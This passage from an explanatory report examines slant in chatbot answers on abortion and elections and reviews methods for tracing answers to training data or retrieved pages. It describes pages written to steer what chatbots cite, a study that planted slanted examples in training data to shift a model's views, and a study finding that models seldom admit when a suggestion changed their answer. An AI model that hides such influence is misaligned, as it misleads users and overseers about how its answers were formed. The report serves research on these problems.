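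Students for Life's *ChatGPT is aiding abortion vendors* (2026) describes a test by one user, who asked ChatGPT plainly how to get an abortion and received links to abortion-rights organisations. Those links answer the question. The group wants chatbots to respond to such questions with pregnancy centres, adoption services and support for parents, but a woman who asked for an abortion provider and got only those would have good reason to complain. The group also alleges that chatbots call abortion opponents biased and unscientific about half the time, yet show no such scepticism towards requests from the other side. That allegation deserves a proper test with matched pairs of questions, which the group didn't report using.

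*Read ChatGPT's Chilling Instructions To Young Girl Seeking Covert Abortion* (Le Mahieu, 2025), an article in the conservative Daily Wire, reports that ChatGPT explained how a minor could get abortion pills without telling her parents, suggested crossing state lines and disparaged pregnancy centres. The first two complaints are mostly about what a chatbot should tell a child and about complying with state law. A developer could restrict such answers for minors without changing how the chatbot describes the abortion debate to adults.

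### Comparing the questions and counts

The audits asked different things, so a count of anti-abortion links in one can't cancel out a count of Planned Parenthood recommendations in another.

| Auditor | What it asked about | What it counted | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and the journalists | Unplanned pregnancy, in seven steps | Links to anti-abortion sites; mentions of Profemina | 252 |
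| Campaign for Accountability | Stopping after the first abortion pill | Phone numbers | 10 |
| MRC Free Speech America | The meaning of "crisis pregnancy center" | Recommendations of Planned Parenthood, or its use as a source | 4 |
| Students for Life | How to get an abortion | Nothing; it describes one user's test | Not stated |

A single chatbot could easily produce all of these results. It might draw on news reports and medical bodies to define a pregnancy centre, and on the centres' own pages to answer a question about reversing the abortion pill. Neither result establishes the chatbot's overall stance on abortion, and none of the auditors calculated a stance score.

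The audits also mix medical errors with political slant. For example, the claim that progesterone reverses mifepristone is a medical one that trials can test. Campaign for Accountability cites two earlier studies of GPT-3.5 that directly assessed medical quality. In one, experts judged 65% of its answers to common abortion questions acceptable but only 8% complete. In the other, the model overstated the risks of taking abortion pills without a clinician and wrongly implied that doing so might cause an ectopic pregnancy or delay its detection. GPT-3.5 has long been superseded, but these results show that a medical error can favour one side even when the answer shows no sign of advocacy.

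An answer can be slanted without containing an error. Heartbeat International does run a helpline, and Planned Parenthood does give medical advice. But Google's description of the helpline and ChatGPT's description of Planned Parenthood both left out the organisation's position on abortion, which a reader would want to know before calling.

Political vocabulary can also cause a factual error that hurts the side using it. Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* (2026) reports that abortion-rights advocates complain that some AI tools take the words "abortion ban" on a web page to mean that no abortion is available. Many laws that people call bans apply only after a certain week or have exceptions. A campaign page that denounces a 12-week ban could therefore lead a chatbot to tell a woman eight weeks pregnant that she cannot legally get an abortion.

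### Referrals from ChatGPT to Women on Web

ChatGPT also sends people to organisations that support abortion rights. Women on Web helps people obtain abortion pills online, including in countries where abortion is illegal, and has measured how many of its visitors come from ChatGPT. The analysis appeared in the journal BMJ Sexual & Reproductive Health in 2026 as *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care*, and Women on Web has summarised it:

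| Year | Clicks from ChatGPT | Requests for abortion pills | Requests per 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 431 | 38 | 8.8 |
| 2025 | 8,623 | 1,167 | 13.5 |

Clicks from ChatGPT rose twentyfold in a year, and requests for pills rose about thirtyfold. Ten countries, most of them with highly restrictive abortion laws, accounted for 57% of the clicks, led by the Philippines, Peru, Brazil, Poland and Mexico. In the Philippines, Brazil, the United States and Indonesia, visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to request pills than other visitors.

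Women on Web notes that chatbot use has grown rapidly, so ChatGPT could have recommended the group at the same rate to many more people. The rise therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT became more favourable to abortion rights. The figures also leave out people who read the group's name in an answer but didn't click, and people ChatGPT sent elsewhere. Researchers would need the same records from Heartbeat International and Profemina to compare the two sides.

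The study has an advantage over the audits because it covers real visits, some of which led to requests for pills, whereas an audit shows what a chatbot tells a researcher pretending to need help. A change in which organisations a chatbot recommends could therefore affect what people do, even if its stance on abortion law stayed the same.

### Why one side's pages may dominate a narrow question

Campaign for Accountability suggests that chatbots give the helpline because anti-abortion groups publish far more about reversing abortion pills than medical bodies do. It estimates from the 30% figure that more than 500 pregnancy centres promote the treatment on their websites. A few medical organisations have published rebuttals.

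Suppose a search for "reverse abortion pill" returns ten pages, and only four medical pages on the subject exist. Even if the search engine ranked those four first, pregnancy centres' pages could fill the other six places. Those six would probably all give the same phone number, while the advice on the medical pages, to contact one's own doctor, would be worded differently on each. A model that condenses the ten pages into a paragraph could easily report the medical caution and then end with the phone number, which is roughly what Google's answer did.

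No single group can fill the results for a broad question such as whether abortion should be legal, because newspapers, courts, universities and both camps have all written about it at length. The imbalance matters most on subjects that few people except campaigners have a reason to write about, such as a treatment that doctors don't offer and so rarely need a page about.

The explanation could also apply to the European conversations. Health services publish instructions and statistics but seldom women's personal accounts, while a campaign can collect accounts that support its case. That would explain why questions about experiences produced the most anti-abortion links. Thin coverage might favour abortion-rights groups in countries where clinics can't openly offer abortions, because Women on Web may be one of the few organisations with a page that answers the question.

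None of the abortion audits tested this cause. Campaign for Accountability proposes it based on the number of websites, but didn't count the pages each chatbot retrieved or compare questions that many pages cover with questions that few do. It also didn't establish whether the number the chatbots gave came from a live search or from training. The European figures and the clicks to Women on Web are consistent with the explanation, but neither was collected to test it.

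An earlier test by the same group came slightly closer to linking answers to online content because Google's AI Overviews show their sources. The Star's *Google's AI Overviews echo anti-abortion messaging, report finds* (2025) describes searches in Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin, three states that require an ultrasound before an abortion. The summaries described the scans as helping women make a well-informed decision, and their sources included pregnancy centres' websites. These citations link the answers to particular pages but can't show that the summaries would have read differently without them.

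The best support for the general mechanism comes from controlled experiments on other subjects. When Yang and colleagues added more one-sided documents to a collection, their models' answers moved further towards that side. Schuster and colleagues found that models gave a claim more weight when it appeared twice, even from the same person. Hundreds of pages with the same phone number therefore probably had some effect, but how much of the result they explain is still unknown.

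A lawsuit may have made it possible to test whether chatbots get pregnancy centres' claims from live search or from training. In 2023 a Massachusetts woman sued a centre that had failed to detect her ectopic pregnancy, and the centre later settled. According to Campaign for Accountability, a representative of a national network of centres then told them not to claim on their websites that they could rule out an ectopic pregnancy. If many centres deleted the claim, researchers could check whether and when chatbots stopped repeating it. A change within weeks would suggest live search, while a change only after the next model came out would suggest training.

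### Pages written for chatbots to cite

Thin coverage can be accidental, but organisations can also exploit it. Companies have long designed pages to rank well in Google, which is called search engine optimisation. The version aimed at chatbots is often called generative engine optimisation.

The writer uses a question people are likely to ask, such as "Can I change my mind after taking mifepristone?", as the page's heading. The first sentence gives a direct answer that makes sense on its own, because a model may receive only a short extract. The rest of the page covers likely follow-up questions and ends with something specific to pass on, such as a phone number. The organisation then puts similar pages on other sites, asks several chatbots the question, and revises the pages they don't cite.

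Amnesty International UK, which supports abortion rights, warns that anti-abortion groups benefit from this practice. In one example it gives, two of the three sources for a Google answer were pregnancy centres. This doesn't prove that the centres wrote their pages with chatbots in mind, since pages designed to attract visitors from ordinary search would look much the same.

Abortion-rights groups are interested in the technique too. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, says that Plan C, which provides information about getting abortion pills, described in its annual report its work to influence what AI platforms say about abortion. Texas Right to Life calls this training AI systems to promote abortion, but publishing or revising web pages is a much less direct form of influence, because the organisation doesn't control whether a developer trains on a page or a chatbot retrieves it.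 An opponent's account is also weak evidence of what Plan C did.

Putting a question at the top of a page and answering it in the first line isn't deceptive in itself. A medical college could fill the gap this way by accurately answering "Can I change my mind after taking mifepristone?", and Planned Parenthood already has a page with a similar question as its heading. The technique becomes deceptive when a page hides who wrote it or pretends to be something else, as imitation local newspapers did before the 2026 midterm elections.

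### Partisan news sites in the midterm elections

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 168 answers from seven chatbots in September 2026. It found that 81 of them (48.2%) cited partisan sites designed to look like local news outlets. Only one answer told the user that a site was partisan.

The disclosure figure is the more worrying of the two. Chatbots sometimes cite partisan sources on political questions, and readers can allow for that if the answer identifies them as partisan. Readers get no such warning from an outlet with a town's name in its title, and a link in a chatbot's answer may make the outlet look even more trustworthy.

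NewsGuard sells its site ratings, including to technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots can't recognise unreliable sites unaided. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the result depends on NewsGuard's choice of questions and its decisions about which outlets are partisan imitations. The 48.2% doesn't measure how often election answers in general cite such sites. A question about a claim that only one of these sites had covered would be far more likely to produce a citation to one than a question about how to register to vote. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit in June found that government sites supplied most of the citations on voting procedures.

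The Washington Post reported in October that one website, the Ballot Brief, was among the sources in 22% of ChatGPT's answers and 75% of Microsoft Copilot's answers.

The gap between the two chatbots suggests that a site's reach depends heavily on the search system each chatbot uses. Neither audit measured how the cited pages changed the text of the answers. Princeton's CITP tested a separate question, the effect of a user's own history.

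Coverage is probably thinner for local elections. Many newspapers may report on a Senate race, but a contest for a county office might get one article or none, so a partisan site that profiles every candidate could be the only source a chatbot finds. The abortion helpline and the imitation newspapers would then be examples of the same weakness, in which chatbots rely on a source because they find few others. The midterm figures are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. A test would compare how often the same chatbots cited the same sites for well-covered and neglected races.

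NPR has reported on fake local news sites that favoured Democrats, so an auditor who looked only for conservative sites would miss some of them. Averaging political leaning could also hide the problem, because a pro-Democratic site in one town would cancel out a pro-Republican site in the next, even though voters in both towns got their information from a campaign they couldn't identify.

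## Tracing an answer back to the content behind it

The audits of abortion and election answers recorded which sites chatbots cited, but not how the answers would have differed without those sites. To trace an answer to a post or page, researchers have to show that removing the content would have changed the answer. How close they can come to showing this depends on whether they can access the training data, the retrieved pages or only the finished chatbot.

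### Searching the training text

The simplest approach is to search the training corpus for the answer's words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduces WIMBD, a tool that counts words, duplicates and web domains in open corpora and searches them for phrases. A researcher could use it to count the documents that contain "unborn child" and list the sites they came from. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that finds phrases of any length in trillions of tokens. The engine sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

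OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace answers from the open OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlaps and ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer. The whole search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds.

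Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer. Suppose OLMo writes that abortion is "a private medical decision", and thousands of documents contain that phrase. OLMoTrace shows a random ten of them. The model could have learned the phrase from any of the others, and might have written it even without those ten. Some of the ten might also quote the phrase to attack it.

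The lack of a match proves just as little, because a few changed words can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a training document contributed to an answer, whether or not they share any words. The standard formula is:

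I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | A training document |
| q | A question together with the model's answer |
| L | The loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability |
| ∇L(z), ∇L(q) | Gradients: lists showing how the loss on each text would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of the Hessian, H, a table of how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the trained parameters |
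| ᵀ | Transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives a single score |

A positive score means that removing z should make the answer less likely. In an invented model with two parameters, let the gradient for q be (2, −1), document A's be (3, 0) and document B's be (0, 2). If H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, A scores 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5 and B scores −1 × 2 / 1 = −2. Removing A should therefore make the answer less likely, and removing B should make it more likely, with B having the slightly larger effect. Without H, the scores would be 6 and −2, and A would wrongly appear to have the larger effect.

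A real model has billions of parameters, so its Hessian is too large to compute and researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used one such approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which is rarely true of language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't always change its behaviour.

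Influence functions and text search often pick out different documents. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared them on an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire training corpus. A standard keyword search returned a passage stating the relevant fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for the paper's influence method, TrackStar. But training the model for one more step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as training it on one retrieved by keyword search.

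This is good evidence that a passage can state a fact without being the passage that most affects the model. The test favours TrackStar, though, because TrackStar's scores come from gradients, which also determine what an extra training step does. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage again at the end, not its effect the first time.

### How accurate influence scores are

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence scores by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the fact or pattern, they checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highest. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it, but for facts the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences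 mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris without France. These may still have helped the model learn the fact, so ranking them highly wasn't necessarily an error.

Tracing an answer is harder when many documents say the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Political arguments would presumably be hard to trace for the same reason, because thousands of people repeat them in slightly different words.

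Yu and colleagues also found a partial fix. The usual loss gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently, even when those words state the fact. When the researchers used a different loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 examples slanted against abortion to a post-training dataset and trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. Negative answers to ten test questions about abortion rose by 60%. Their method for ranking training examples by influence placed more of the planted examples near the top than an older method did. In a parallel test with examples slanted against Joe Biden, it placed just over 60% of them in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for the older method and the 20% expected by chance. Deleting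 that top fifth would still leave more than a third of the slanted examples in the data and would remove many harmless ones.

Panda and colleagues are more concerned that influence scores change from one training run to the next. Scores from their method varied 64% less than those from the older method, but a score from a single run is still weak evidence of a particular post's influence.

The best results come from following each document's effect through the whole training run. *MAGIC* (2025) does this, and it predicts almost perfectly what happens when 1% of the training data is removed. Other methods scored below 0.4 on the same measure, where 1 means the outcomes are ranked perfectly. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and it requires repeating the training run exactly, which outsiders can't do for ChatGPT or Grok.

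A single post may leave little effect to find. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models, including a particular 194-token passage once, early in training, for some of them. Fifty steps later, those models predicted the passage measurably better than the others, but no difference was detectable by the end of training. For one of the two passages tested this way, the final comparison was too noisy to detect even an effect as large as the original one, so the evidence that the effect faded comes mainly from the other passage.

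It may therefore be more useful to ask which group of documents produced a general tendency. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measured influence on a trait, such as sycophancy, instead of on one answer. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the trait became much weaker. The same approach could be tried with a model's stance on abortion, but the study didn't test political views. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also found that no tracing method was best on every task and that simpler tools sometimes did as well.

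### Removing and swapping retrieved sources

Retrieved pages are easier to study than training data because researchers can change them without retraining the model. They can first ask each question with search on and off to measure the overall effect of search. They can then save the retrieved pages and remove them one at a time.

Let s(q, D) be the average stance score of repeated answers to question q when the model receives the set of documents D. The effect of one source, d, is:

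effect of d = s(q, D) − s(q, D without d)

If the answers average +0.30 with a Reddit thread among the sources and +0.10 without it, the thread's effect is +0.20.

This calculation can fail when two sources make the same point. Suppose the score is +0.40 with two near-identical posts, +0.40 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Removing either post changes nothing because the other is still there, so each has a measured effect of 0, although together they account for the whole +0.40.

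Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found this problem in questions about long documents that stated the same fact in several places. They first hid the passage that the benchmark listed as the source, then hid every copy they had found. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 53% of the answers stayed correct after both steps, so it often had some other way to reach the answer, perhaps from its training.

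The easiest solution is to remove all the similar posts together. Researchers can also divide the credit between the posts using Shapley values, which *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies to retrieved documents. A Shapley value is a document's average effect over every order in which the documents could be added. In the example above, whichever post comes first adds 0.40 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.20.

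The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because five documents have 32 possible subsets and ten have 1,024. *ContextCite* (2024) avoids most of this computation by removing random groups of sources and fitting a simple equation to the results. In one example, 32 such removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Removing a page also shortens the model's input and moves the other pages up, which could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the page's content. Replacing it with a page of similar length avoids this. The result then depends on the replacement, so a study has to report which page it used.

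Asking a chatbot which sources affected its answer doesn't work well. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, then repeated the questions without the suggestion to see whether it had changed the answer. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 at identifying whether the suggestion had affected them, where random guessing would score 0.50. When a suggestion had changed their answer, nine of the eleven models acknowledged it at most 31% of the time.

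### Before-and-after comparisons

Outsiders often can't control which pages a closed chatbot receives, but they can ask it the same questions regularly and see whether its answers change when its sources do. A chance to do this came in August 2026, when Promptwatch recorded a sudden fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations.

A simple comparison of the two periods would also pick up any general change in ChatGPT. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting the change on control questions, such as those on other contested topics where ChatGPT seldom cited Reddit in the first place:

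estimated effect = (abortion after − abortion before) − (control after − control before)

If the abortion score fell from +0.20 to +0.10 and the control score from +0.15 to +0.12, the estimate would be −0.10 − (−0.03) = −0.07. Repeating the calculation on dates with no known change would show how often a shift that large happens anyway.

The control questions can't account for other changes that affected only the abortion answers. OpenAI might have released a new model or edited its rules on abortion the same week, or a court might have issued a major ruling. If the API still offers the old model version, researchers can test both versions on the same day to see how much of the shift comes from the model.

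Unannounced changes to models make it harder to trace an answer to its source. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They found gradual drifts and sudden shifts, some of which matched announced updates while others had no known explanation. Their survey separated questions whose answers could change with the news from those whose answers should stay the same. A sudden change in answers to the second group suggests that the model or its settings changed.

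The questions must also stay fixed, because events change what people ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared real conversations from just before and after an election result was announced, and found that politics came up more often afterwards. Someone comparing the chatbots' answers in those conversations could mistake a change in what users asked for a change in the chatbots.

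### A study of Reddit's effect on abortion answers

None of the studies covered so far measures how much Reddit threads move a search-enabled chatbot's answers on abortion. A removal and swap test could do so, using a model available through an API. The researchers would save the search results for each question once, turn off the built-in search, and give the model the saved pages in four conditions:

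| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No search | The question alone |
| Original results | The top pages, including Reddit threads |
| Reddit replaced | The same pages, with each thread swapped for the next-ranked page from another site |
| Opposite threads | The same pages, with each thread swapped for one of similar length that takes the other side |

The questions would cover distinct issues, such as time limits, exceptions, pills, public funding and parental consent. Half would use neutral wording, and the rest would be split evenly between the two camps' vocabularies. Each question would need at least one Reddit thread in its results, which could rule out many questions. In Goyal and colleagues' test of advice questions, GPT-5 searched for only 20% of queries and GPT-4o mini for 3.6% when the models could choose whether to search.

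Before seeing any answers, human coders would label each question's threads as mostly for or mostly against legal abortion. Without this step, threads that pushed answers in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. The main result for each question is:

effect = a × (score with original results − score with Reddit replaced)

Here a is +1 for threads in favour of legal abortion and −1 for threads against it, so a positive effect means the answers moved towards the threads' position.

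The researchers would first remove links and source names that could reveal the condition. Two judge models from different companies would then score each answer from −1 to +1, and people on both sides of the abortion debate would score a sample as a check. Refusals would count as 0 in the main analysis, and a second analysis would leave them out. Readers would rate framing separately.

The number of questions needed, n, depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, δ, and on how much the results vary:

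n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + 2ω²/r) / δ²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across questions, ω is the standard deviation of repeated answers to one question, and r is the number of answers per question in each condition.

The inputs here are invented. Let τ = 0.3, ω = 0.6 and δ = 0.10, which is equivalent to one answer in ten moving from neutral to one side. With ten answers per condition, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.072) / 0.01, which rounds up to 128 questions.

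| Answers per condition | Questions needed | Total answers in four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 184 | 3,680 |
| 10 | 128 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 99 | 7,920 |

Extra repeats are a poor substitute for extra questions, because they don't reduce the differences between questions. If only a third of the candidate questions had suitable threads, the researchers would have to start with 384 to end up with 128. They would need more questions to test whether the model follows abortion-rights threads more readily than anti-abortion ones. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two effects would take 255 questions for each side, because random variation in both groups affects the comparison.

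With 128 questions, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.08, would count against an effect of 0.10 or more. An estimate of 0.05 would be inconclusive because its interval, from −0.02 to +0.12, would include both zero and effects large enough to worry about. The researchers should publish these rules before collecting any answers.

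The opposite threads provide a further check. If the arguments in the threads shape the model's answers, the opposite threads should push those answers the other way. If they push the answers the same way as the original threads, something else about Reddit pages, such as their format, is probably responsible.

Even a clear effect could matter little in ordinary use. If threads shifted answers by 0.10 but appeared in the results for only 5% of abortion questions, the average shift across all answers would be 0.005. The study would also not measure the effect of anything the model had learned from Reddit during training, because that would affect all four conditions.

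### Methods compared

The table includes the corpus correlations, training experiments and language comparisons from earlier sections.

| Method | Access needed | Does it show cause? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The training corpus | No | The model may have learned the same words elsewhere |
| Corpus correlations | A sample of the corpus and the model's answers | No | Different corpora can fit almost equally well |
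| Influence functions | The training data and the model's parameters | Only as an estimate | Many documents making the same point are hard to trace |
| Training experiments | A model that researchers can train | Yes, for that model and text | Commercial training differs in scale and mixture |
| Language comparisons | The chatbot | No | Texts in two languages differ in more than their politics |
| Search on and off | A search setting | Yes, for search as a whole | It doesn't identify the page responsible |
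| Removing or swapping sources | Control over the model's input | Yes, for the sources tested | Similar sources can hide each other's effect |
| Before-and-after comparisons | The chatbot, over a long period | Only if nothing else relevant changed | Developers make changes without announcing them |
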